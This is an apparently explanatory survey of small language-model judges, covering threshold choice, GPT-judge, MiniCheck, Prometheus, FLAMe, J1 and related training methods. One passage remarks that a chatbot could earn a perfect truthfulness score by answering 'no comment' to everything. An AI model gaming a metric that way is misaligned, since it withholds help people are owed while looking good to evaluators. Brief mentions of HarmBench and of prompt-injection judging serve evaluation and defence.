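A pointwise judge can still benefit from pairwise training. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes versions of Qwen 3 8B trained to give yes-or-no verdicts on six criteria. For each training answer, the researchers generated another answer to the same question that should get the opposite verdict, and kept it only if a separate check confirmed this. The models were trained on both single answers and pairs but judged one answer at a time in use. This approach beat Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best prompted model in the test, by 11.8 points. Learning two tasks at once can increase errors on single answers, so adding pairs helps only if the model learns enough about the criterion from them to outweigh that increase.

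## Judges trained for a single criterion

The narrowest kind of judge answers one question about one text, usually with a yes or a no. The retailer might train one to decide whether the returns policy supports a reply. Such a judge is normally a classifier that estimates the probability that the answer is yes. The user picks a threshold, often 0.5, and counts every estimate above it as a yes.

Each training example is a single text with its own label. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Unlike a reward model's score, a classifier's number should mean the same thing for every question, at least on data like its training data, so the retailer can use one pass mark for replies about parcels and replies about returns.

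### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the retailer tests a judge on 1,000 replies that its staff have labelled, 100 of them as bad. The judge estimates the probability that each reply is bad and flags the reply if the estimate is above the threshold.

| Threshold | Bad, flagged | Bad, missed | Good, flagged | Good, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 270 | 630 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 |
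| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 18 | 882 |

Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts false alarms from 270 to 18 but increases missed bad replies from 5 to 40. Recall, the share of bad replies that the judge flags, falls from 95% to 60%. Precision, the share of flagged replies that are bad, rises from 26% to 77%.

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. If a missed bad reply costs the retailer $20 and a false alarm costs $1 of staff time, the errors cost $370 at a threshold of 0.2, $490 at 0.5 and $818 at 0.8. If a missed bad reply costs only $2, the totals are $280, $130 and $98, and the highest threshold becomes the cheapest.

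At a threshold of 0.5, the judge is 89% accurate, slightly worse than a judge that flags nothing. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the accuracy on each class:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of bad replies flagged + share of good replies passed)

This gives 85% at a threshold of 0.5 and 50% for a judge that flags nothing.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how common bad replies are, but precision does. If s is the share of bad replies, r is the recall and f is the share of good replies that the judge wrongly flags, then:

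precision = s × r / (s × r + (1 − s) × f)

At the 0.5 threshold, r is 80% and f is 10%. Precision is 89% if half the replies are bad, 47% if a tenth are, and only 7.5% if one in a hundred is. In that last case, the judge would flag 10,700 of the retailer's 100,000 replies, including 9,900 good ones. A judge that does very well on a test set that is half bad can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a chatbot that rarely makes mistakes.

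The judge's probabilities have the same problem. Developers often train on a set with about as many bad examples as good ones, because bad examples are otherwise too rare to learn from, and the judge then expects bad replies to be equally common in use. The correction uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

real odds = judge's odds × (odds of a bad reply in use / odds of a bad reply in training)

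If a judge gives a reply a 0.6 probability of being bad, the odds are 1.5. If half of the training replies were bad but only a tenth are bad in use, the corrected odds are 1.5 × (1/9), or about 0.17, which is a probability of 14%. This correction assumes that good and bad replies each look the same in training and in use. Choosing the threshold on a few hundred labelled replies from the real chatbot is usually safer.

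### Truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (2021) contains 817 questions written to elicit popular misconceptions from language models. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Because human grading is expensive, Lin, Hilton and Evans also fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, called GPT-judge, to judge the answers. GPT-judge takes a question and an answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

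The researchers trained GPT-judge on about 6,900 true and false reference answers that they had written and about 15,500 language-model answers that they had labelled by hand. All 817 questions appeared in training, because GPT-judge only had to grade new models' answers to those same questions. It needs no reference answer when grading, but its training already included reference answers to each question.

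To test GPT-judge on unfamiliar models, Lin and colleagues left one of four model families out of the training data and measured accuracy on that family's answers. Accuracy ranged from 79.8% to 96.2%, though they summarise it as 90 to 96%. The table compares GPT-judge with BLEURT, which they used to measure whether an answer was closer to the true or the false reference answers. The last column shows the accuracy of giving every answer the same verdict, using whichever verdict is correct more often.

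| Source of the answers | GPT-judge | BLEURT | Same verdict every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion, standard prompt | 96.2% | 90.8% | 79.6% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, long-form prompt | 79.8% | 67.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 83.1% | 61.4% | 56.4% |
| UnifiedQA, 2.8 billion | 91.1% | 70.5% | 53.9% |
| A person | 89.5% | 72.1% | 94.0% |

GPT-judge did well on models quite different from those it had learned from, such as UnifiedQA, which has a different architecture and writes very different answers. GPT-judge did worse on long answers. For example, one answer included a joke that the Loch Ness Monster was the largest animal in the loch, then correctly named the Atlantic salmon, and GPT-judge marked it false.

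The human answers were true 94% of the time, so calling them all true would have been more accurate than using GPT-judge. GPT-judge must have rejected true answers in at least 4.5% of cases. When Lin and colleagues built it, the best language model they tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions. A judge with the same error rates would be much less useful for a model that is nearly always right, because precision falls when bad answers are rare.

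Lin and colleagues counted "I have no comment" as true, because it asserts nothing false, so a chatbot could get a perfect truthfulness score by refusing every question. They therefore trained a second judge to assess whether an answer is informative. With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 gave true answers to 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

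GPT-judge no longer runs. It was built on Curie, a GPT-3 model hosted by OpenAI, which the company scheduled for shutdown on 4 January 2024, according to *PSA* (2023), a notice on its developer forum. OpenAI told developers in *GPT-4 API general availability* that anyone who wanted to keep using fine-tuned models after that date would have to fine-tune replacements on newer models. Fine-tuning gave researchers no lasting control over the judge because OpenAI held the weights.

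The training data remained available, so others could rebuild the judge. Ai2's *truthfulqa-truth-judge-llama2-7B* is a replacement built on Llama 2, which anyone can download and keep. Ai2 also released a replacement for the informativeness judge. It warns that both are meant to grade new models' answers to the fixed set of questions and may fail on new questions. Scores from the old and new judges are not strictly comparable, since the judges may make different mistakes.

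### Support by a source

A judge can be trained to check only whether a given document supports a claim. This is easier than judging whether the claim is true, because it doesn't require prior knowledge of the facts. But a claim can match the document and still be false, for example when the document is outdated.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes a judge built on Flan-T5, a text generator with 770 million parameters. The judge takes one document and one sentence, and scores whether the document supports everything in the sentence. When there are several documents, the sentence passes if any one of them supports it. The judge labels a sentence "unsupported" whether the document contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

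The task is hard for two reasons. One sentence may contain several facts, each of which needs support, and the support for one fact may be spread over several sentences. MiniCheck's developers had GPT-4 create training examples with both difficulties. Applied to the retailer, their first method would work like this:

1. Start with a claim, such as "Maya can return her boots for free", and split it into separate facts if it contains more than one.
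2. For each fact, have GPT-4 write two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "Members can return any order for free" and "Maya is a member and ordered boots".
3. Have GPT-4 write a document that includes both sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. Leave out one of the sentences and have GPT-4 write the document again. The new document no longer supports the claim, provided a further check by GPT-4 confirms that the remaining information isn't enough.

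The documents that support a claim and those that don't are nearly the same, so the judge can't succeed by checking whether the claim and the document share a topic.

The second method starts with real documents, so the training data is more like the text the judge will read in use. The developers split each document into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each part in a sentence. They then removed one sentence at a time from a part and checked which facts in the summary the remaining text still supported. They also compared each summary with the other two parts of the document, which might support it indirectly.

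The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The developers added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing collection for testing whether models can tell if one text implies another, choosing examples that earlier models got wrong. They tested the judge on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten collections of human-labelled claims. The table shows average balanced accuracy and the cost of all 13,000 checks.

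| Judge | Kind | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | prompted | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million | trained | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | prompted | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore, 355 million | trained | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | prompted | 69.6% | $4.75 |
| Flan-T5, 770 million, ANLI only | trained | 61.4% | $0.24 |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The last row shows how important the training data were. The same Flan-T5 model scored 13 points lower after training on 163,000 ANLI examples, more than four times as many as MiniCheck used. AlignScore, the best earlier specialised judge, was trained on 4.7 million examples.

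Results varied widely between the collections included in the averages. GPT-4 scored 80.4% on claims from Wikipedia with citations, against MiniCheck's 72.2%, but MiniCheck scored 74.6% on ClaimVerify, which contains answers from search engines, against GPT-4's 67.6%. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to experts' questions, both scored about 59%, not far above chance. A company should therefore check how a judge performs on documents like its own.

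Splitting each claim into separate facts before judging didn't help. It changed GPT-4's score by only 0.3 points while doubling the cost, and it lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. Moving the threshold may not help much either, since *MiniCheck* notes that most such judges return scores close to 0 or 1. The judge's main practical limits are that it gives no reasons and that its training data is only in English.

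These results show that good training data let a very small model match the best large models of early 2024. They don't establish that MiniCheck would match current large models, which are far more capable than GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

### The SEAHORSE comparison

In a more recent comparison, Gehrmann tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on data from *SEAHORSE* (2023), a collection of 96,645 summaries in six languages. Human raters had judged the summaries on six yes-or-no questions, including whether everything in the summary is attributable to the source article. The collection's developers fine-tuned a separate 13-billion-parameter model, based on Google's mT5, for each question.

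Gehrmann left out summaries of how-to guides because the source texts weren't available. That left 7,793 of the 18,330 test summaries, all of news articles. The large models had to answer yes or no, and Gehrmann adjusted their prompt on separate validation data so that poor wording wouldn't hurt their performance.

The dedicated model's Pearson correlation with the human labels was 0.59. The prompted models' correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, and their accuracies from 70.1% to 73.9%. A smaller dedicated model, with 1.2 billion parameters, reached 0.55 in the original 2023 tests. An mT5 model trained on general data about whether one text implies another, without any SEAHORSE labels, reached only 0.43, so general training for a related task was not enough to beat most of the prompted models.

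Gehrmann cautions that annotation artefacts, such as the raters' habits, may explain part of the result. Only the dedicated model could learn these, because its training labels came from the same project as the test labels and its training articles came from the same collections as the test articles. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, much more often than the human raters did, so they seem to share a standard somewhat different from the raters'. Gehrmann concludes that it is still unclear whether large judges have caught up with dedicated models on this task.

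The gap also calls for caution because the two kinds of judge may have been tested on different data. The 0.59 is exactly what *SEAHORSE* reported in 2023 for its full test set, which includes how-to guides, and the other two baselines also match the 2023 figures. Gehrmann therefore seems to have copied these figures instead of running the dedicated model on the 7,793 summaries.

The dedicated model also appears to have had the advantage of giving graded scores, which would be consistent with its 2023 results. A graded score carries more information than a yes or no and usually correlates better with the labels. If the model's scores followed a normal distribution, splitting them into yes and no at the midpoint would lower the correlation from 0.59 to about 0.47, which is within the range of the prompted models. The real loss is probably smaller, because classifier scores tend to cluster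 near 0 and 1, but graded scoring could still account for a good part of the difference between the dedicated and prompted models.

On this question, the human raters' Krippendorff's alpha was 0.47. Alpha measures agreement and, like kappa, corrects for chance. For yes-or-no labels, it is roughly the correlation one would expect between two raters, so the prompted models matched a rater's label about as well as another rater would. The dedicated model did better, probably because it had learned from tens of thousands of labels how a typical rater decides.

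The dedicated model did as well on mFACE, a separate collection of rated summaries in 45 languages, as a model trained on mFACE itself. Both models' scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the attribution labels. This is good evidence that a judge trained for one criterion can apply it in new languages, although both collections defined attribution in the same way and used similar news articles.

### Safety

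Safety classifiers are among the most common single-criterion judges, because many companies use them to filter a chatbot's replies as well as to grade them. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. It takes a list of harm categories, such as violence or criminal planning, followed by a conversation, and returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with the codes of the categories concerned. Users can also treat the probability of the word "unsafe" as a score and set a threshold.

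The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark for attempts to make chatbots misbehave, takes a description of a harmful task and a chatbot's response, and returns "yes" if the response carries out the task and "no" otherwise. Suppose someone asks the retailer's chatbot how to alter the date on a receipt, and it agrees to help but gives useless instructions. Llama Guard may still label the reply "unsafe" because the conversation is about fraud, but the HarmBench classifier should return "no" because the reply doesn't explain how to do it. Llama Guard's verdict is more useful for deciding what a chatbot may say, and the HarmBench classifier's is more useful for measuring how often an attack succeeds.

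Small judges compare well with large ones on safety, though the recent figures come from judges trained more broadly than these two. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on the safety part of RewardBench 2. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a small model that returns only probabilities came within about two points of GPT-6 on safety. Recognising a dangerous answer usually takes less reasoning than checking a proof, which would explain why small models do well. But in both tests the judges chose the better answer to a prompt, while a filter has to judge a single reply with no other to compare it with.

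A company also has to check that a safety classifier defines harm the same way it does, since the classifier may not follow a new criterion reliably. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot has to discuss overdoses, and a classifier trained on a stricter policy could flag many of the chatbot's best answers.

### Several criteria in one model

A team that wants to judge six criteria could train a separate model for each, as SEAHORSE did. But keeping six models of 13 billion parameters each in memory takes a lot of hardware. A design that needs less memory shares one model between all the criteria and trains only a small addition for each.

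The simplest addition is a separate output layer, often called a head, for each criterion. The shared model reads the text once and produces a list of numbers, from which each head computes its own score. This is very fast, but the list has to contain the information needed to score every criterion.

An adapter gives each criterion more room to specialise, because it also changes the calculations inside the model. In one common kind, a layer that normally multiplies its input x by a large matrix W computes this instead:

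output = W × x + B × A × x

All criteria share the same fixed W, but each has its own A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If A has 8 rows and B has 8 columns, together they contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Adapters for six criteria would then add about 2.3% to the size of that layer. However, the model generally has to process the text again for each adapter.

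Luna-2, by Goel and colleagues (2026), uses a shared small language model with one adapter head for each criterion. According to *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Luna-2 returns each verdict as a single token, which takes less computation than writing out reasons. This design suits a company with many criteria because it can add one by training a small adapter, without changing the existing judges.

### Giving each criterion to its best judge

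Teams can also assign criteria to different existing models without training them. Dussert (2026) tested this in *Who judges the judges?*, using compliance with European rules for AI and data protection. Four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters judged 49 chatbot replies on five criteria. For each reply, the models answered four yes-or-no questions on one criterion, such as whether the reply admits its limits where that matters. Dussert ran the test with the questions in three different orders.

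The table shows the average agreement with the expected answers for the two models that Dussert ended up using.

| Criterion | Replies | Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | Qwen 3, 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 10 | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| Human oversight | 10 | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| Data privacy | 10 | 70.8% | 65.0% |
| Non-manipulation | 10 | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Prompt injection | 9 | 81.5% | 37.1% |
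| All five | 49 | 69.1% | 60.2% |

Phi-4-mini was the best single judge, at 69.1%. Using Qwen for transparency and human oversight, and Phi for the rest, raised the total to 72.6%. Almost all of this 3.5-point gain came from transparency, where Phi did no better than guessing. Averaging the scores of all four models gave only 61.8%, because the weaker judges offset the stronger ones.

This gain is weak evidence for the method. Dussert chose the best judge for each criterion and measured the result on the same 49 replies, so the combination was almost certain to look better than any single judge. With only nine or ten replies per criterion, luck can easily determine which model comes first. Dussert estimates that each criterion's score is uncertain by about 15 percentage points in either direction, or closer to 30 after accounting for the relationship between the four questions on each reply.

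In a rough check using the published scores, most of the apparent gain from picking the best judge for each criterion disappears when only the order of the questions changes. Picking the judges using only the runs with the questions in their original order gives a combination that scores 78.1% on those runs, 6.2 points better than Phi alone. With the questions reversed, the same combination leads Phi by only 0.6 points (75.1% against 74.5%), and with the questions in the third order, by 2.1 points (62.8% against 60.7%). Another model, Gemma 3 4B, beats both in that third order with 69.1%. New replies would be a harder test than reordered questions.

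The idea is still reasonable, since the models seem to differ by criterion. Qwen's 37.1% on prompt injection is worse than guessing and too far below Phi's 81.5% to be luck. A team that wants to try it should choose its judges on one set of labelled replies and measure the result on another. But it should first try adding examples to the prompt. When Dussert gave the models five labelled examples per criterion, Phi's agreement rose by 8.3 points and Gemma's by 11.8, though Qwen's didn't improve.

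## Small judges that read a rubric

A judge trained for one criterion needs new labels and more training if the retailer changes what it wants to measure. A rubric judge avoids this by reading the criterion from a rubric, which the retailer sends along with the answer. The rubric describes a quality and what each score means. In a rubric for apologies, a 5 might mean that the reply takes responsibility for the customer's problem, and a 1 that it blames the customer. To judge clarity instead, the retailer writes another rubric and keeps the same model.

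Large general-purpose judges already grade by reading a rubric. Small models are worse at applying rubrics outside their training data, so developers train them on a wide range of rubrics.

### How Prometheus learned to use rubrics

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Prometheus*, fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-4 generated almost all the training data:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
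2. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked it to invent new ones and reword them. Ten rounds brought the total to 1,000 rubrics.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, since a rubric about formality is of little use for a mathematics problem.
4. For each instruction and each score from 1 to 5, GPT-4 wrote an answer that should earn that score, with feedback explaining why. It also wrote a second answer worth a 5, to serve as the reference.

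The training set has 100,000 examples, 20,000 for each score. Prometheus receives the instruction, answer, rubric and reference answer, and learns to write the feedback and then the score.

GPT-4 wrote each answer in this training data to fit a score chosen in advance, whereas most training data is made by scoring existing answers. Writing to a set score makes bad answers easy to collect, but each label is only the score GPT-4 was told to aim for. When GPT-4 graded answers produced this way, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only about 0.74. The larger Prometheus reached 0.86, both on rubrics from its training and on new ones. It probably did better than GPT-4 partly because it had learned what GPT-4 writes when asked for an answer worth a given score.

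Human ratings are a better test. On 45 answers, each with its own rubric, Prometheus's scores correlated with human scores at 0.897, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. The test didn't include coding or mathematics. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus's correlation runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the result doesn't show whether Prometheus or GPT-4 is the better judge.

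Prometheus did much worse on three sets of questions from other sources. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.47 with GPT-4's on each set, while GPT-4's own scores from repeated runs had correlations of 0.84 to 0.95. The training still helped a great deal, since Llama 2 without it had correlations of only −0.02 to 0.27.

### The reference matters as much as the rubric

Kim, Shin and colleagues also trained versions of the smaller Prometheus, each without one part of the training data. The table shows how each version's scores correlate with the intended scores on familiar and new rubrics, and with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat questions.

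| Left out | Familiar rubrics | New rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Leaving out the rubric hardly affected Prometheus's performance on familiar rubrics, probably because GPT-4 had written each instruction to suit its rubric, so the instruction often revealed the criterion. On new rubrics, leaving it out lowered performance by 0.10, which is good evidence that Prometheus uses the rubric it receives. Leaving out the reference answer lowered performance on new rubrics by more than twice as much. On Vicuna Bench, the two omissions had about the same effect. A reference shows the judge what a top answer looks like, so it doesn't have to work one out itself.

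The retailer can change the criterion Prometheus applies by writing one new rubric, but to get the best results it also needs a reference answer for every question.

### Merging a scoring judge with a pairwise judge

The first Prometheus can only score single answers. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) set out to train one model that could also choose the better of two answers. They made the extra training data by pairing existing answers. Each of the 20,000 instructions had five answers with different scores, which gave ten pairs per instruction and 200,000 in total, each with a known winner. GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the answers in each pair.

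The obvious next step is to train one model on both kinds of data. But this made the model worse at scoring than training on scores alone. The researchers therefore fine-tuned two copies of the same starting model, one on scores and one on pairs, and averaged their parameters:

θ_merged = α × θ_scores + (1 − α) × θ_pairs

Here θ is the full list of a model's parameters, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If a parameter is 0.30 in the scoring model and 0.10 in the pairwise model, an α of 0.5 gives 0.20 in the merged model. It is the same size as each original, so it takes no more compute to run.

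The main results use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly drops some of the changes made by fine-tuning and scales up the rest before averaging. DARE-Linear did only slightly better than plain averaging for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The table compares the training methods for two starting models, Mistral 7B and the much larger Mixtral 8x7B. "Scores" is the average correlation with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, and "pairs" is the average agreement with human choices on three others.

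| Training | Mistral: scores | Mistral: pairs | Mixtral: scores | Mixtral: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompted | 0.417 | 64.1% | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| Scores only | 0.539 | 64.8% | 0.625 | 64.4% |
| Pairs only | | 72.6% | | 75.4% |
| Both at once | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Compared with training on both at once, merging raised the scoring correlation by 0.14 for Mistral and 0.08 for Mixtral. The Mistral gain may be slightly too high, because the paper's main results give the merged model a lower figure on one benchmark (0.617 instead of 0.659), which would reduce its average to 0.610. When judging pairs, merging added 3.9 points for Mixtral and 0.4 for Mistral, the latter too little to matter.

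When Kim, Suk and colleagues merged two scoring models or two pairwise models that differed only in their random seed, the result was slightly worse than a single model. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the two kinds of judgment, though they say they can't fully explain it.

On FLASK, a benchmark with human scores for 12 criteria, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 reached a correlation of 0.545 with the human scores. Mistral without the judge training reached 0.377, Claude 3 Opus 0.573 and GPT-4 0.679. Prometheus 2's result is strong for its size, but it again depended on having a reference answer. Without one, its correlation fell by 0.12 to 0.425, while GPT-4's fell by only 0.06. Prometheus 2 is also limited to scoring from 1 to 5 and choosing between two answers, so other scoring schemes would need separate testing.

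### Auto-J and FLAMe

Auto-J, from 2023, is a single 13-billion-parameter model trained for both kinds of judgment. According to *Reformatted Alignment* (2024), Auto-J's training data cover real user questions in 58 scenarios, and the model writes a critique with each verdict. *Self-Judge* (2024) reports that Auto-J was distilled from GPT-4.

Kim, Suk and colleagues found that Auto-J agreed with human choices on 76.6% of the pairs in its own test set, compared with 83.1% for GPT-4. On a separate set of 221 pairs, Auto-J chose the answer that people preferred 75.6% of the time, but gave that answer the higher score only 46.6% of the time. For the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2, the figures were 74.7% for choosing and 74.2% for scoring. Some of the gap between Auto-J's two figures may come from ties, where it gave both answers the same score. Even so, a user of Auto-J could get a different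 winner by switching from comparing answers to scoring them.

Google trained FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter judge, on human judgments instead of GPT-4's. For *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) collected 5.3 million human judgments from earlier research, covering 102 tasks such as rating translations, checking summaries against their sources and finding bugs in code. They rewrote every task in one format, with instructions, the text to judge and the human verdict. Each dataset took three to four hours to prepare, partly because the researchers had to ask its creators about unclear instructions.

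Training raised the starting model's accuracy from 62.9% to 86.0% on RewardBench and from 54.8% to 81.1% on LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark for checking claims against documents. GPT-4 scored 85.9% and 80.6% on the same benchmarks. Another 50 training steps on four sets of pairs raised FLAMe's RewardBench score to 87.8%. This suggests that a broadly trained judge is a good starting point for a more specialised one.

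Vu and colleagues report that FLAMe beat all the prompted judges on 8 of 12 benchmarks. That count uses the best of three FLAMe versions on each benchmark, and the original version alone led on only five. Most tests also sampled just 256 examples per task, so an accuracy figure could be off by about six points either way. FLAMe's 12-point lead in choosing between continuations of a text is convincing, but its 0.6-point lead in judging poems is too small to be. It is safer to say that FLAMe roughly matched the best general-purpose judges of early 2024.

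### Training a judge to reason first

Prometheus and Auto-J learned to imitate GPT-4's explanations. A judge trained by reinforcement learning instead writes its own reasoning and needs only the correct verdict for training, but most questions about quality have no known answer.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) solved this by creating pairs of answers in which one should be worse. For mathematics problems, the worse answer reaches the wrong result. For ordinary requests, a language model first alters the request and then answers the altered version. If the customer asks how long they have to return shoes, the altered question might be how long they have to exchange them. The reply to that question can be fluent and polite, but it should answer the original question less well. They used 22,000 such pairs and no human labels.

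The judge earns a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer and 0 otherwise. In a stricter version, it earns the reward only if it is right with the answers in both orders. The training method, called GRPO, has the judge produce several judgments of the same pair and compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge produces eight judgments of the two replies about returns, and six are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right judgment has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes the text of the right judgments more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a right judgment gets the same reward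 whether its reasoning is sound or bad.

The table shows accuracy before and after this training. EvalPlanner was trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimisation. The last two columns show consistent accuracy, which requires the right verdict in both answer orders. FollowBenchEval tests whether answers meet several explicit requirements, so it is closest to judging with a rubric.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
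|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 69.5% | 54.0% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| EvalPlanner, 8 billion | 83.0% | 68.1% | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| J1, 8 billion | 85.7% | 73.4% | 42.0% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 85.4% | 69.5% | 48.6% | 52.2% |
| J1, 70 billion | 93.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion, prompted | 90.6% | 88.6% | 68.9% | 71.7% |

Training raised the small model's scores on every benchmark, by 10 to 19 points. This brought it roughly level with an untrained model almost nine times its size on the first two benchmarks, but not on the two harder ones.

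### A pointwise judge trained on pairs

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the pairs to train a judge that scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10. The judge earns a reward if it gives the better answer in a pair the higher score. This is useful because pairs with a known better answer are easier to collect than reliable scores.

On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise judge was right on 57.7% of pairs, while the best pairwise version was right in both orders on 45.4%. Much of this difference comes from the measure, which gives a pairwise judge no credit when its answer changes with the order. A pointwise judge gives the same scores in either order, though its ties count as wrong. If ties count as half right, the pointwise judge scores 61.7%, and the pairwise judge averages 58.5% over the two orders. On another benchmark, PPE Correctness, the same calculation gives 58.5% and 58.3%,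 so the two kinds of judge are about equally good there.

As with a reward model, the training checks only which answer scores higher, so the scores don't give the retailer a reliable pass mark.

### Judges that write their own rubric

J1 learned during training to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the candidates against it. Some developers build this procedure into the judge. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes explicit criteria as a recent trend, with the criteria coming from people, another model or the judge itself.

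*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained judges of 7 to 32 billion parameters to sort each request into one of two types. For ordinary conversation, the judge writes a weighted rubric and compares the answers item by item. For mathematics, code and other reasoning, it first solves the problem, then compares the answers with its solution. The Qwen-based versions were trained first to imitate about 8,700 examples written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3, then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

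The best 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% over three benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o at 77.7%. Its largest gains were on reasoning tasks. On RM-Bench, it scored 91.8% in mathematics, where the previous best was 73%. But the best 7-billion-parameter version averaged only 73.9%, below the 77.5% of an older 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that generates no reasoning.

Better data can also matter more than reasoning. In Nandakishore's test, the newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 reward model scored higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than any version of J1 or RM-R1. Skywork-V2 was trained on far more pairs than J1, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better with equal data. Still, a team that only needs to rank answers has little reason to choose one of these small reasoning judges, which also cost more to run. J1 typically writes 300 to 500 tokens before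 its verdict, while a reward model writes none. A reasoning judge makes more sense for a team that needs to read the reasons behind a verdict.

Solving the problem before grading an answer may not suit the smallest judges. *J4R* (2025) tested CompassJudger, another family of trained judges, with a prompt that left out this usual step. This helped the 7-billion-parameter version but slightly hurt the 14- and 32-billion-parameter ones. A small model is more likely to get the problem wrong, and it may then mark down a correct answer that differs from the model's own.

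### Rewarding the scores as well as the winner

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, gave small judges a more detailed reward. They started from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and used JudgeLM's training data, in which GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 10. The judge earns:

- 2 points for putting the two answers in the right order, or −1.5 otherwise
- 1 point for matching both scores exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the scores are off by no more than 2 in total
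- 0.2 points if the order is right and the gap between its scores is at least as large as GPT-4's
- 1 point for using the required format, with penalties for errors

If GPT-4 scored two replies 8 and 5, a judge that scores them 7 and 5 gets 2 + 0.6 + 1 = 3.6 points, while one that scores them 5 and 7 gets −0.5.

On PandaLM's human-labelled pairs, the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with people 64.0% of the time before training, 73.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 78.3% after reinforcement learning. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 68.5%, 70.6% and 77.7%. The comparison is useful because both training methods used the same starting models and data. An extra reward for longer reasoning didn't raise the larger model's agreement.

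Chen, Hu and colleagues also report that their smaller judge beat GPT-4, but the GPT-4 figure of 66.5% comes from the original 2023 PandaLM paper. DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.7%, slightly above both JudgeLRM models. The gains also seem to depend on the test, since JudgeLRM had the lowest reported average, 64.3%, on the three benchmarks used for RM-R1.

### Whether special training is necessary

All these judges started from general models, and newer general models may be good enough without the extra training. The broadest evidence on this is Laddha and colleagues' June 2026 test of 16 models that had not been trained as judges. Two other models attempted problems from eight benchmarks, and each judge marked their solutions correct or incorrect. With the correct answer in the prompt, the judge mainly had to compare it with the solution's answer.

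Size made little difference above about 4 billion parameters. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.22%, just behind Phi-4's 89.55%. Scores fell more quickly in smaller models. Qwen 3 with 0.6 billion parameters reached 76.4% at best, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion reached 65.5% at best.

On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the two solvers got 95.5% and 82.5% right, so a judge that accepted every solution would be about 89% accurate. The top judges scored 92 to 97% on mathematics, which is better than that baseline but less impressive than it first looks. Laddha and colleagues left out proprietary models such as GPT-4, so their results can't show whether small judges match the largest models.

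Some judges scored 2 to 7 points higher on individual mathematics benchmarks when they did not reason first, probably because checking whether two numbers match takes little reasoning. On WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3's score from 71.4% to 94.6%. Laddha and colleagues attribute such gains to the common sense these tasks require. But the judge already has the correct answer, so some of the gain may come from reasoning helping it find the solver's final choice in a long response.

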